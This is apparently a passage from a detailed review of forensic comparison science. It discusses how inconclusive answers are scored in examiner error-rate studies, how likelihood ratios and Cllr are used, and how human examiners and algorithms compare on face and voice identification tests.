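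Some researchers who publish the usual rates deny treating inconclusives as correct. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend their study of handwriting examiners by saying that inconclusives count neither as errors in their false positive and false negative rates nor as correct answers in their true positive and true negative rates. That is accurate, and a reader who sees all four rates can work out how often examiners abstained. The false positive rate, which is the figure most often quoted in court, is not enough on its own to work this out.

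Few researchers would count every inconclusive as an error. In 2020 Scurich and Itiel Dror argued that an inconclusive is an error when the evidence was good enough for a decision, and suggested that a panel of experts or the majority answer in the study should determine when it was. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, insist that a proficiency test must score every answer. Their main example is a commercial test from 2023 in which examiners assessed four bullets, none of them fired by the gun in question. Three of the bullets were difficult, and for these 19.2% of the answers were false identifications and nearly half were inconclusive. The test company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Leaving the inconclusives out would raise the false identification rate to more than a third, and counting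 them as errors would put the total error rate at about two thirds.

One participant in that test wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, so they reported the definite conclusion that seemed closest. If the rules about abstaining can turn an inconclusive result into a false identification, the two kinds of result cannot be scored as though they were unrelated.

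The standard objection to counting an inconclusive answer as an error is that the examiner has made no claim that could be false. Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, calls such an answer a void. Counting it as an error requires somebody to decide what the examiner should have said, which is a value judgement. Guyll and colleagues point out that relying on a panel for that decision can have perverse results, because an examiner who correctly identifies a pair would be marked wrong if the panel thought the evidence insufficient.

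Luby and Kadane look for a middle way in the pattern of the answers. Imagine two studies, each with eight examiners and four pairs, and each with 25% of answers inconclusive. In one, two examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six always decide. In the other, all eight examiners call the same pair inconclusive and decide on the rest. The abstentions in the first study come from the examiners, and those in the second from the choice of pairs. Luby and Kadane therefore measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between pairs. They assign to the examiners a share of the inconclusives equal to

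examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + pair variance),

and treat only that share as potential errors. They call the result a failure rate instead of an error rate, and find it much higher than the error rates that the original studies published. Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns, but asks how an inconclusive can be a potential error across a whole study if it cannot be one in a single case.

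The method can show whether a study's inconclusive rate is due more to the examiners or to the test material. It cannot show that examiners who abstain more are at fault, since they may be right to be cautious.

**Reporting them separately.** Swofford and colleagues, who work at NIST, want studies to publish the full table of three answers for each true state, as in the first table above. They consider an inconclusive neither correct nor incorrect, but appropriate if the examiner followed the laboratory's procedure and inappropriate otherwise. To show what summary figures leave out, they describe two hypothetical methods with equal AUCs and the same false identification and false exclusion rates, all 1%. The first returns "inconclusive" for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the second does the reverse. An inconclusive from the first method therefore has a likelihood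 ratio of 0.25, which is evidence of different sources, while one from the second has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is evidence of a common source.

Real examiners show the same split. In the cartridge-case tests by Guyll and colleagues, examiners called 36% of different-source pairs inconclusive, but only 6% of same-source pairs. The researchers concluded that an inconclusive result favours innocence, so prosecutors should disclose it to the defence. The FBI's earlier fingerprint study showed the opposite pattern. Luby and Kadane calculate that its examiners failed to reach a decision 2.2 times as often on same-source pairs as on different-source pairs, counting prints they had judged unusable as non-decisions.

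Cuellar and colleagues offer a compromise for anyone who still needs an error rate. Following US guidance on medical tests, they would calculate it twice, counting every inconclusive first as an identification and then as an exclusion. For the FBI/Ames cartridge cases, this gives false positive rates of 51.4% and 0.92%. The range is too wide to establish whether the method is accurate, but it shows that the published figure of about 0.9% is weak evidence by itself.

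Reporting separately is the soundest of the four options, because a reader can calculate the rates for the other three from the full table but cannot recover the table from a single rate. However, it gives courts six numbers instead of one, which may not satisfy judges who ask for "the error rate."

### When one side may abstain

The dispute matters even more when examiners are compared with an algorithm that has to answer every pair. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner with an inconclusive option uses two thresholds, identifying pairs above the upper one and excluding pairs below the lower one. Noise is most likely to cause mistakes on the pairs in between, and those pairs drop out of the examiner's error count.

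Suppose an examiner and an algorithm each compare 1,000 pairs. The examiner decides on 600 and gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The algorithm answers all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong, or 8%. The examiner appears more accurate, with a quarter of the algorithm's error rate.

A fair comparison lets the algorithm skip 400 pairs as well. These should be the pairs with scores closest to its threshold, where it has the least evidence either way. If 70 of its 80 errors are among them, it makes 10 errors on the remaining 600, or 1.7%, and is slightly more accurate than the examiner. If only 40 are among them, it makes 40 errors, or 6.7%, and the examiner is more accurate. The result depends on whether the algorithm's scores show which of its answers are doubtful.

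The algorithm has to choose its own pairs to skip. Scoring it only on the 600 pairs that the examiner answered would remove the pairs the examiner found hard but keep those that are hard for the algorithm. The tester should also set the two thresholds on other data, because choosing them after seeing the answers would make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. A single overall error rate can hide a drop in one kind of error and a rise in the other, so the tester should report both false identifications and false exclusions at the matched share.

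Testers can also make the comparison equal by requiring examiners to answer every case. Cuellar and colleagues note that one group of firearms researchers used this forced-choice design. It gives a complete set of answers, but examiners never have to make a forced choice at work. Scurich and Albright prefer asking for a confidence rating with every judgement. Testers could then compare examiners and algorithms at any share of cases answered, and see whether one is more accurate throughout or only when both answer just the cases they are most confident about.

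Cllr needs no special rule for abstention. Someone who has no idea gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which adds a penalty of exactly 1. That is larger than the penalty for a good answer and much smaller than the penalty for a confident mistake.

### Turning examiners' words into likelihood ratios

Examiners' conclusions can be scored with the Cllr formula once each type of conclusion has a likelihood ratio. The simplest way to calculate one is the division shown earlier for the phrase "strongly support". For the invented examiner above, the ratio is 70 ÷ 2 = 35 for an identification, 25 ÷ 38 = 0.66 for an inconclusive and 5 ÷ 60 = 0.08 for an exclusion. These ratios give the examiner a Cllr of 0.50. This score makes the examiner look slightly better than it should, because the same answers are used to calculate the ratios and to test them.

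One weakness of this method is that it gives every identification the same value, whether the bullet was pristine or badly damaged. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) uses the FBI/Ames answers to give each pair its own value. It does this with an ordered probit model, which infers examiners' impressions of a pair from the spread of their answers.

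The 173 examiners chose between identification, elimination (the firearms term for exclusion) and three grades of inconclusive, which lean towards the same gun, towards neither, or towards different guns. The model assumes that an examiner's impression of each pair falls on a line from support for different guns to support for the same gun, and that the examiners' impressions of any one pair form a bell curve. Four thresholds divide the line into five stretches, one for each answer. The researchers fixed the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5 to set the line's scale, and estimated the two inner ones from the data.

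They then looked for the centre and width of the curve that best reproduced the answers to each pair. Two same-source bullet pairs show how this works:

| Pair | Identification | Inconclusive (three grades) | Elimination | Centre of curve | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–6 | 30 | 12, 6, 2 | 2 | 4.88 | 5.4 |
| G–G | 36 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 8.15 | 5,106 |

To get the likelihood ratios, the researchers added together the curves of all the same-source pairs and scaled the total to an area of 1, then did the same for the different-source pairs. The likelihood ratio at any point on the line is the height of the combined same-source curve divided by the height of the combined different-source curve. Each pair's likelihood ratio is the value at the centre of its own curve.

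Among bullet pairs that most examiners identified, the ratios ranged from about 5 to more than 100,000. For cartridge cases, they ranged from about 8 to 800. As a check, Aggadi and colleagues also used the simple method. Examiners identified 77% of same-source bullet pairs and 0.79% of different-source ones, which gives a ratio of 97. The ratio for cartridge cases was 92.

These values are far below what the word "identification" suggests. Aggadi and colleagues cite research in which both examiners and lay people took the word to mean a likelihood ratio above 100,000. Suppose a court read the invented examiner's answers that way, with 100,000 for an identification, 1 for an inconclusive and 1/100,000 for an exclusion. The Cllr would rise from 0.50 to 0.90, and most of the benefit of the examiner's work would be lost because of the wording.

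Morrison (2025), in a commentary on the paper, welcomes the move towards likelihood ratios but argues that these ones are unsuitable for casework. Morrison, who also worked on the voice study by Basu and colleagues, makes three main objections:

- The model pools many examiners, and the one who testifies may be much better or worse than average.
- A ratio learned from a mixture of easy and hard material may be wrong for the conditions of a particular case.
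- The examiners knew they were being tested. In a later study, firearms examiners gave substantially more inconclusive answers when they realised that a sample was a test.

Aggadi and colleagues suggested that examiners could place a case among about six benchmark pairs with known likelihood ratios and use its position to estimate its own ratio. Morrison notes that they did not try this.

Morrison's remedy is to start with the results of many examiners and update them with the individual examiner's results on blind tests slipped into everyday work. As those results accumulated, the likelihood ratio would reflect the group's record less and the examiner's own more. A statistical model could include terms for the examiner and for the difficulty of the material and, where data are scarce, borrow from similar cases. In the long run, Morrison would prefer likelihood ratios calculated from measurements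 of the marks themselves.

Biedermann has a more basic objection to any method of this kind. The ratio measures how much weight an examiner's "identification" carries as evidence, but an examiner can reach that conclusion from a clear fingermark with twenty features or a poor one with fewer than ten. Biedermann would drop the three categories and have experts report how distinctive the observed features are. Aggadi and colleagues accept the distinction and say it explains why their ratios are so much smaller than the 10,000 to 10 billion reported for software that compares the bullets and cartridge cases directly.

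Some of these objections matter less when comparing examiners with algorithms. The ratio describes the examiner's statement and not the marks, but this is not a drawback here because the test measures the accuracy of that statement. Mixed conditions also matter less, provided examiners and algorithms judge the same pairs. Pooling remains a serious problem because each pair's position on the line summarises the answers of dozens of people. In the FBI/Ames data, these pooled positions ranked every same-source pair above every different-source pair. This gives an AUC of 1, which should not be credited to any individual examiner. A fair test would calculate likelihood ratios separately for each examiner, using answers from outside the test, and treat the algorithm's scores the same way.

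## Face comparison on the same image pairs

The fullest comparison of examiners and algorithms on the same faces is *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), in which Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested 184 people and four algorithms on 20 pairs of photographs. The best algorithm scored slightly above the median examiner. Later papers often cite the study as evidence that algorithms have caught up with the experts. Its results support a narrower claim, although newer algorithms have since done better on the same pairs.

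### The people and the algorithms

The researchers recruited five groups. The 57 facial examiners came from five continents and do slow comparisons that can be used in court. The 30 facial reviewers are trained to do quicker comparisons that give police leads. The 13 super-recognisers have an unusual talent for faces but no formal training in comparing them. The 53 fingerprint examiners were a control group with forensic training in another field, and 31 undergraduates represented the general public.

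Everyone rated the same 20 pairs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people, on the seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The students did so in one sitting. The others had three months, and the examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools. The test was limited to 20 pairs because the examiners had told the researchers beforehand that they were willing to compare that many in three months.

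The algorithms were neural networks from 2015 to 2017, labelled A2015, A2016, A2017a and A2017b. The researchers checked that none of them had trained on pictures from the collection that supplied the test images. Three of the study's authors had an interest in the two newest algorithms, as named inventors on a patent application covering parts of them. O'Toole (2020), in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, reports that the test was originally proposed for people only. The algorithms were added later, when O'Toole's laboratory gained access to software from a US intelligence research programme.

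| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above a student at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5%, by definition |

The algorithms scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, from oldest to newest. In two years, their scores rose from the median student's level to just above the median examiner's.

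Individuals differed much more than the medians suggest. Every group except the students included somebody with a perfect score, and every group of face specialists included somebody who scored below the median student. A2017b scored higher than 73% of the face specialists, but 20 of the 57 examiners (35%) did better than the software. A court hears from one examiner, so the median is only a rough guide to whether the software would have done better in that case.

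The fingerprint examiners beat the students despite having no training in faces. *Jack of all trades, master of one* (2024) found a similar pattern among 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, who outperformed novices in each other's specialties but did best in their own. Some of the face examiners' lead over the public may therefore come from a general skill at comparing images.

### What 20 pairs can show

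The test had 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, so each AUC is calculated from only 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. A2017b, the best algorithm, scored 0.958 before rounding, or 92 of 96. The median examiner's 0.93 is about 89 of 96, about three fewer.

One awkward photograph can lower a score by that much. If an algorithm scores a single same-person pair below four of the different-person pairs and ranks every other pair correctly, it loses four comparisons and scores 0.958. With 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, a textbook formula gives such a score a standard error of about 0.045, which is larger than the gap of 0.03. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because both sides judged the same pairs, but a different set of 20 pairs could easily have reversed the order. Recruiting more examiners would not have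 helped much, since it would only have measured more precisely how examiners do on these 20 pairs.

The examiners' median was 0.25 higher than the students', a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the three groups of face specialists were not statistically significant, however, even though their medians ranged from 0.83 to 0.93.

### What the AUC hides

Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, list how many of the 57 examiners gave each rating to each pair. From their table it is possible to count the errors examiners would make at different thresholds:

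| Rating treated as "same person" | Same-person judgements | Different-person judgements | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 only ("strongly support") | 158 of 684 (23%) | 4 of 456 (0.9%) | 26 |
| +2 or +3 | 355 of 684 (52%) | 28 of 456 (6.1%) | 8.5 |
| Any leaning to "same" (+1 to +3) | 537 of 684 (79%) | 62 of 456 (14%) | 5.8 |

All three rows describe the same examiners with the same AUCs. A court that heard only the "strongly support" conclusions would rarely hear a false one, but three quarters of the true matches would not get a conclusion that strong. A detective who followed up every conclusion that leaned towards "same" would catch most of the true matches, but would also pursue an innocent person in about one in seven of the different-person comparisons.

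The errors are also concentrated in a few pairs. Three of the eight different-person pairs account for 41 of the 62 wrong leanings. On one same-person pair, 22 examiners were undecided, 21 leaned to "same" and 14 leaned to "different".

No such table exists for A2017b, because the researchers set no threshold for it. Even with a threshold, its false identification rate could only have been a multiple of 12.5%, because the test had only eight different-person pairs. The study therefore cannot show whether the algorithm or the examiners would make fewer false identifications in practice.

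The ranking of two real systems can reverse at a strict threshold. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) compared two well-known face networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, in *Beyond ROC-AUC*. FaceNet had the higher AUC, but ArcFace recognised more of the same-person pairs when each network was set to let through one different-person pair in 1,000. Both differences were statistically significant.

The examiners' confident mistakes were rare in both directions. They gave −3 to a same-person pair in 1.8% of judgements. Super-recognisers gave +3 to different people about as rarely as the examiners did, but wrongly gave −3 more often, and the students made confident mistakes of both kinds far more often. Caution explains part of this, since forensic professionals of all kinds used the ends of the scale less than the students and super-recognisers did. It doesn't explain everything, because when Hahn and colleagues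 compared examiners with super-recognisers, the more confident people in both groups tended to be more accurate.

### How strong "strong support" was

A likelihood ratio of 26 is low for "strongly support". On the scale of the Association of Forensic Science Practitioners, strong support means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey reach similarly low figures with the ordered probit method described earlier for firearms. Their ratios for the 12 same-person pairs run from 0.89, which very slightly favours the wrong answer, to about 27. For the pair with the highest ratio, 30 of the 57 examiners answered "strongly support". The researchers conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

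The 2018 scale had no numbers attached to its phrases, so an examiner who chose +3 had not claimed a ratio of 1,000. This defence doesn't apply to the proficiency tests of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which printed a range of ratios beside each phrase. On the same-person pairs in its 2018 and 2022 tests, the highest calculated ratio was about 50. For a typical pair whose ratio favoured "same person", three quarters of the examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher ratio than the calculated one. The highest ratios in two commercial testing programmes were 264 and 506, still below 1,000.

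A harder objection to answer is that tests of this size cannot confirm a large ratio. Suppose all 57 examiners had given +3 to every same-person pair and to none of the different-person pairs. Even with no errors in 456 judgements, the true rate of false +3 ratings could be as high as about 0.7%, so the test would have guaranteed a ratio of only about 150. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, and the researchers accept that their ratios apply only to casework of similar quality and difficulty. Their reanalysis shows that the available tests do not support the strong wording. That wording may be justified for sharp, well-matched photographs, but showing this would take many more pairs.

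The reanalysis covers examiners and teams of examiners, and leaves out the algorithms.

### How the pairs were chosen

The 20 pairs came from 9,307 photographs of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame during one academic year with a good camera and from roughly the front. Phillips, Yates and colleagues wanted pairs hard enough to stretch experts without reducing students to guessing, and they searched for them in three steps:

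1. A combination of three leading algorithms from 2006 sorted the pairs by difficulty. From the two hardest levels, the researchers took the 84 same-person and 84 different-person pairs that the best quarter of students in earlier experiments had most often got wrong.
2. They made a second pool of pairs on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely, giving every same-person pair a lower score than the different-person pairs.
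3. They ranked both pools by how difficult the pairs had been for examiners in an earlier test with 30 seconds per pair.

The final test used 12 pairs from the first pool and 8 from the second.

Choosing pairs because a person or algorithm got them wrong lowers their score, partly because some of those errors reflect bad luck and not real difficulty. The errors used here came from students, examiners and algorithms from 2006, not from the four networks being tested. This probably lowered people's scores more than the networks', unless the networks shared the older algorithms' weaknesses. The second pool may have favoured people. It came from research on how people recognise others by their bodies when the face is misleading, and face algorithms don't use the body.

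A later test shows how large the penalty can be for an algorithm that was used to select the image pairs. In *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, Jeckeln, Yavuzcan and colleagues (2023) used the ArcFace network to find difficult pairs of Black faces and of White faces, and kept the 20 pairs that untrained people most often got wrong. On these, ArcFace scored 0.20 for Black faces and 0.12 for White faces, far worse than guessing. A second open-source network, not used in the selection, scored 0.72 for Black faces and 1.00 for White faces. Testing only ArcFace would have given the false impression that algorithms in general do very badly on these pairs.

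### The same network on two tests

An earlier test shows how much a ranking depends on the image pairs. In 2014, 27 examiners at a professional meeting judged 84 pairs, half of them same-person, with 30 seconds for each. Fourteen other people at the meeting, who had no training in face identification, and 32 students took the same test. In 2015, NIST announced that the examiners were far more accurate than non-experts "and even computers". Averaging all the examiners' ratings gave an AUC of 0.997.

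In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) ran an older-generation neural network by Parkhi and colleagues on the same 84 pairs. It scored 0.947, better than most of the 73 participants, although more than half of them were not examiners. The 2018 study cites the same network for A2015, which scored 0.68 on that study's 20 pairs and did no better than the median student.

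The two versions may not be identical. The 2025 paper measured the similarity of two faces by adding up the differences between their lists of numbers, while the 2018 article describes its measure in an appendix rather than the main text. A different measure could change the score somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.27. The more probable cause is that the 2018 pairs were selected much more strictly. The same network, or one that had changed little, could therefore rank above most people in one test and level with students in the other.

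### Newer algorithms and harder faces

Jeckeln and colleagues also tested two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, which were among the best in NIST's ongoing evaluation in 2022 and 2023. Both scored a perfect 1.0 on the cross-race pairs and on the original 20 pairs from 2018. The 105 untrained people who took the cross-race test had median scores between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on their race and the race of the faces. On the 2018 pairs, their median was 0.60.

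No examiners took part, but the 2018 examiners had already judged the 20 original pairs, which allows a rough comparison. The commercial systems did better than the median examiner, who scored 0.93, and as well as the few who made no errors. A system with a perfect score on 20 pairs could still make a fair number of errors on other faces. The photographs have also been available under licence for years, so the systems may have trained on them, and outsiders usually can't check.

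Jeckeln and colleagues warn that their result does not show that face recognition algorithms are now equally accurate for all races. Human accuracy also varies with race, since people generally recognise faces of their own race better. Training may not remove this difference. Forensic examiners were more accurate than untrained people on faces of their own race, but only about as accurate on faces of another race.

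Examiners and networks were compared again on ENFSI's 2018 proficiency test. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler et al., 2023) gave the same test to several more groups. It also has 20 pairs, 13 of them showing the same person, but the images are closer to those in casework. Some came from webcams, photo booths and phones, and some had been scanned or sent by WhatsApp. All showed the face from the front.

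| Group | Number | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 0.97 |
| Individual examiners | 16 | 0.91 |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 0.88 |
| Open-source networks | 10 | 0.88 |
| Novices | 106 | 0.76 |

The differences between individual examiners, super-recognisers and networks were small enough to be due to chance. The laboratories, which worked in teams of two to seven people, were more accurate than all of them. The researchers do not know how the teams reached their answers or which tools they used. Averaging people's judgements with an algorithm's also raises accuracy (covered in a later section).

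Groups with equal AUCs again behaved differently. Super-recognisers took about an hour over the test and examiners nearly nine hours. Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident "same person" answers to pairs showing different people, which no examiner gave. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time and super-recognisers almost never. On the different-person pairs, the networks' similarity rankings were weakly negatively correlated with people's (−0.19 on average), although seven pairs are too few to say much about why.

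Identical twins are harder to tell apart than unrelated people. In *Twin identification over viewpoint change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2022) showed 87 students pairs of photographs of the same person, unrelated people or twins. With two frontal photographs, the students' average AUC was 0.97 for telling the same person from unrelated people and 0.87 for telling the same person from a twin. When one photograph was in full profile, the averages fell to 0.87 and 0.65. A network of the type tested in 2018 scored 1.0 on unrelated people and 0.96 on twins. Its accuracy also fell as the difference in viewing angle grew, but it matched or beat every student in all but one condition.

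The researchers expect that examiners would have done better than the students, and two aspects of the test support this. The researchers cropped the photographs to the inner face, but *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) finds that foreheads and ears are among the features that best predict a correct decision. Time also matters with twins. In an earlier experiment that Parde and colleagues describe, untrained people told twins apart 79% of the time after a two-second look and 93% of the time when they had longer. Examiners train for slow, feature-by-feature comparison, so the twin result is good evidence that the network beats the public but weak evidence about how it compares with examiners.

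### Poor images

The camera image in the robbery example was small, grainy and taken from above. The tests so far mostly used clear faces, and frontal ones except in the twin study. People do badly when the picture is very small. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to compare sharp police photographs with shrunken ones. With ten pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, yet their average confidence was 77%. With five pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 71%.

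Trained examiners make many errors on poor images. Merino and colleagues describe an older test by Norell and colleagues with surveillance footage, in which 17 forensic experts were right 94–99% of the time on the best images and 45–54% of the time on the worst. Merino and colleagues also cite OSAC's advice that algorithms typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Because Norell and colleagues tested only people, their results do not show whether an algorithm would fail before or after an examiner as the same images got worse.

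The most realistic recent test has the same limitation. In Ramon and Vowels (2026), *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, 270 Berlin police officers completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from authentic police material. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better as a group on all five police tests, but the laboratory tests did not reliably predict how individual officers would perform. Ramon and Vowels also criticise the 2018 study for classing people as super-recognisers if they had scored above average on any published test of the ability. If that included people of ordinary ability, the group's median of 0.83 understates what real super-recognisers can do.

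Recent papers disagree about how the best people compare with algorithms. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025) describes neural networks as at least equal to the best people. Ramon and Vowels consider the question open for super-recognisers. The first view fits the results on clear photographs, where the leading commercial systems have reached perfect scores. There is too little evidence to favour either view on the footage that police often have to work with.

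## Voice comparison under the conditions of a case

Police often have voice recordings that are as poor as their camera footage. Basu and colleagues tested people and an algorithm on recordings of that quality in a three-part study published between 2022 and 2024. They based it on a real case in which the unknown speaker was on a noisy landline call and the known speaker was in an interview. They used clear recordings of Australian men and knew who was speaking in each one. They added background chatter and telephone compression to one recording in each pair, and an echo and ventilation hum to the other.

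Their algorithm, E3FS3, works much as face algorithms do and gives each pair of recordings a likelihood ratio. The people in the study were members of the public, not examiners, because the researchers wanted to know whether a judge or jury could do as well as the algorithm by listening. This matters because expert evidence has to help the court (a rule covered in a later section).

### Listeners on their own

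The researchers recruited 169 people online: 53 who were familiar with Australian English, 61 North American English speakers and 55 Spanish speakers. All had a university degree, as a judge would. Each person compared 61 pairs of recordings, and in 31 of those pairs both recordings were of the same speaker. The clips lasted about 15 seconds and could be replayed. Participants answered with likelihood ratios, as described earlier.

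The algorithm's Cllr was 0.42 and the best listener's was 0.51. Many listeners had a Cllr of 1, which means their answers gave no information, or higher, which is worse: 30 of the 53 Australians, 33 of the 61 North Americans and 41 of the 55 Spanish speakers. If a likelihood ratio above 1 counts as "same speaker" and one below 1 as "different speakers", the algorithm was right 87% of the time, and no listener matched it. Before the test, most of the Australian listeners overestimated how many pairs they would get right.

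Some of the worst scores came from listeners overstating their certainty. One answered 100 for almost every pair, in favour of either one speaker or two, and had a Cllr of 2.29. Another always answered 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. The Cllr formula implies that both were wrong on roughly a third of the pairs, so they could tell voices apart about equally well. If the first listener had always answered 2, the score would have been close to 0.92, still more than twice the algorithm's.

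### The tendency to hear two people

Compared with the algorithm, more than 90% of the listeners leaned towards "different speakers". On average, their likelihood ratios were a little over half the algorithm's. Noise and echo seemed the likely cause, since they make two recordings of the same man sound less alike. Basu and colleagues tested this in the second part of the study, using 58 of the 61 pairs. They warned a new group of North Americans that the recording conditions would make the voices sound more different than they were. Other groups heard the original clean versions of the same speech.

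Neither change removed the bias, and it may even have been slightly stronger with clean recordings. The cause may be more general, as people seem to take the normal variation in one person's voice as a sign of several people. In studies by Lavan and colleagues, people sorted short, clear recordings of two unfamiliar speakers into piles, one for each person they thought they heard. The typical listener made between 4 and 14 piles, depending on the speakers.

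Algorithms can make the same mistake as people when someone deliberately changes their voice. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested people and speaker-recognition systems on clips of such voices. The systems made more errors than on ordinary speech. Non-experts consistently judged the most different-sounding clips to be from different people, although they knew that only two speakers had recorded all the clips. People who knew how flexible the voice is did no better than chance on those clips.

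Jurors could be biased in the opposite direction, because they know that the police have charged the defendant, whereas the listeners in these experiments knew nothing about a crime. Basu and colleagues did not test how such knowledge changes what people hear.

Clean recordings helped the algorithm more than they helped the listeners. Its Cllr fell to 0.10, while the best Australian listener scored 0.23 and the best North American 0.42. The gap in errors was much smaller, since the algorithm made one mistake in 58 pairs and the best Australian listener made two. On clear speech, an exceptional untrained listener can decide almost as accurately as the algorithm, but states the strength of the evidence less well.

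### Groups of listeners

Because juries can discuss what they hear, Bali, Basu and colleagues tested groups of Australians on video calls in the last part of the study. An elected foreperson played the recordings. Each member first answered alone, and then the group had to agree on a likelihood ratio without voting or averaging. The researchers wanted 12 people in each group, but only one of the 23 groups they analysed was that large. Larger groups did not score noticeably better or worse than smaller ones.

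| Recordings | Pairs | Listeners | Algorithm's Cllr | Best human Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As poor as in the case | 61 | 169 individuals | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Clean | 58 | 106 individuals | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| As poor as in the case | 12 | 23 groups | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The groups did better than individuals and better than the average of their own members' separate answers. The median group had a Cllr of about 0.68, and the algorithm beat 18 of the 23 groups. The comparison is closer when errors are counted instead. With answers of 1 treated as errors, the algorithm had a lower error rate than 13 groups, tied with 8 and did worse than 2. With those answers left out, it did better than 10 groups, tied with 5 and did worse than 8. Basu and colleagues give more weight to the Cllr result because error counts don't reflect the strength of each answer. With only 12 pairs, though, one lucky answer changes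 a group's error rate by about eight percentage points.

The choice of the 12 pairs also put the algorithm at a disadvantage. The researchers spread them evenly over the range of likelihood ratios that the algorithm had given in the earlier test, so the set contained a disproportionate share of pairs that were difficult for it. In random draws of 12 pairs from the original 61, the algorithm typically scored about 0.41, compared with 0.60 on the chosen set. The ArcFace network had a similar but larger disadvantage when researchers used it to find difficult faces. On a random set of pairs, the algorithm would probably have beaten more than 18 of the groups.

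### How fair the test was

The short clips probably also put the algorithm at a disadvantage. In pilot tests, 122 pairs had tired the listeners, so the researchers halved the number of pairs and cut each recording to about 15 seconds. The full recordings lasted 46 seconds for the telephone call and 126 seconds for the interview, and the same algorithm had scored 0.21 on a larger set of these. Listeners might have gained less from the extra speech. In an earlier experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, people could listen for as long as they liked but stopped after 18 seconds on average. Their pooled answers had an equal-error rate of 27%. An algorithm of that period had a rate of 7% when it used 20 seconds of each recording and 23% when it used 5 seconds.

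Listeners can do better than an algorithm when recordings are very short. Park and colleagues tested both on clean sentences lasting less than two seconds. After calibration, the listeners' averaged answers had a Cllr of 0.425, against 0.737 for an older type of algorithm. Newer algorithms handle short recordings better. However, the recording of an unknown speaker in a criminal case is often short, so the 15-second result may not apply to a shouted threat or a few words on an answering machine.

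The algorithm had an advantage because the researchers had calibrated it on recordings made under the same conditions, but had not calibrated the listeners' answers. A reviewer argued that the listeners may have done badly because they lacked training and did not fully understand the task of giving a likelihood ratio, and suggested calibrating their answers to make the comparison fairer. Basu and colleagues replied that nobody trains judges to identify speakers or calibrates their judgements, so untrained, uncalibrated listeners are the right ones to test.

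The reply answers the legal question well, but it leaves open whether the algorithm is better at telling voices apart. A 2022 study by Hughes and colleagues, which Basu and colleagues review, did calibrate the human answers. Listeners from the UK compared speakers of southern British English, and the researchers tried several ways of combining and calibrating their answers. The best of these gave a Cllr of 0.69, against 0.26 for an algorithm of the same generation as E3FS3. The best individual listener had an equal-error rate of 13%, against 4% for the algorithm. The equal-error rate doesn't depend on how people use numbers, so the algorithm's advantage over untrained listeners cannot be due to calibration alone.

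The study's listeners also worked at home without supervision. The researchers accept that many probably took less care than a judge would, although they doubt that judges in general would beat the best listeners. Basu and colleagues have an interest in the result. Some of them belong to the laboratory at Aston University that developed E3FS3, and Morrison directs a company that charges clients for voice comparisons. They declare the company's work in their papers and have published the test recordings, so others can repeat the experiment.

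### Trained phoneticians

None of these results shows how a trained examiner would compare with the algorithm. Examiners in this field are often phoneticians, who study speech sounds. They transcribe the recordings and compare the pronunciation of particular sounds, rhythm, melody, and word choice. This takes far longer than listening to two clips.

The main tests that included such people are NIST's Human Assisted Speaker Recognition evaluations of 2010 and 2012, which were open to experts and novices and let them use software. NIST made the 2010 test difficult, as described in *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition (HASR) in NIST SRE10* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2010). An automatic system scored a large number of pairs of recordings, and the organisers kept pairs from different speakers that scored as similar and pairs from the same speaker that scored as dissimilar. They then listened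 to these pairs and chose the most confusing.

Twenty entries took the short test of 15 pairs, 6 of which had the same speaker, and gave 133 wrong answers out of 300. Answering "different" every time would have produced 6 errors, and eleven entries made more than that. Only eight entries took the full test of 150 pairs, and they made between 28 and 77 errors each. Answering "different" every time would have produced 51, and six of the eight made more. Greenberg and colleagues concluded that the entries compared unfavourably with the automatic systems.

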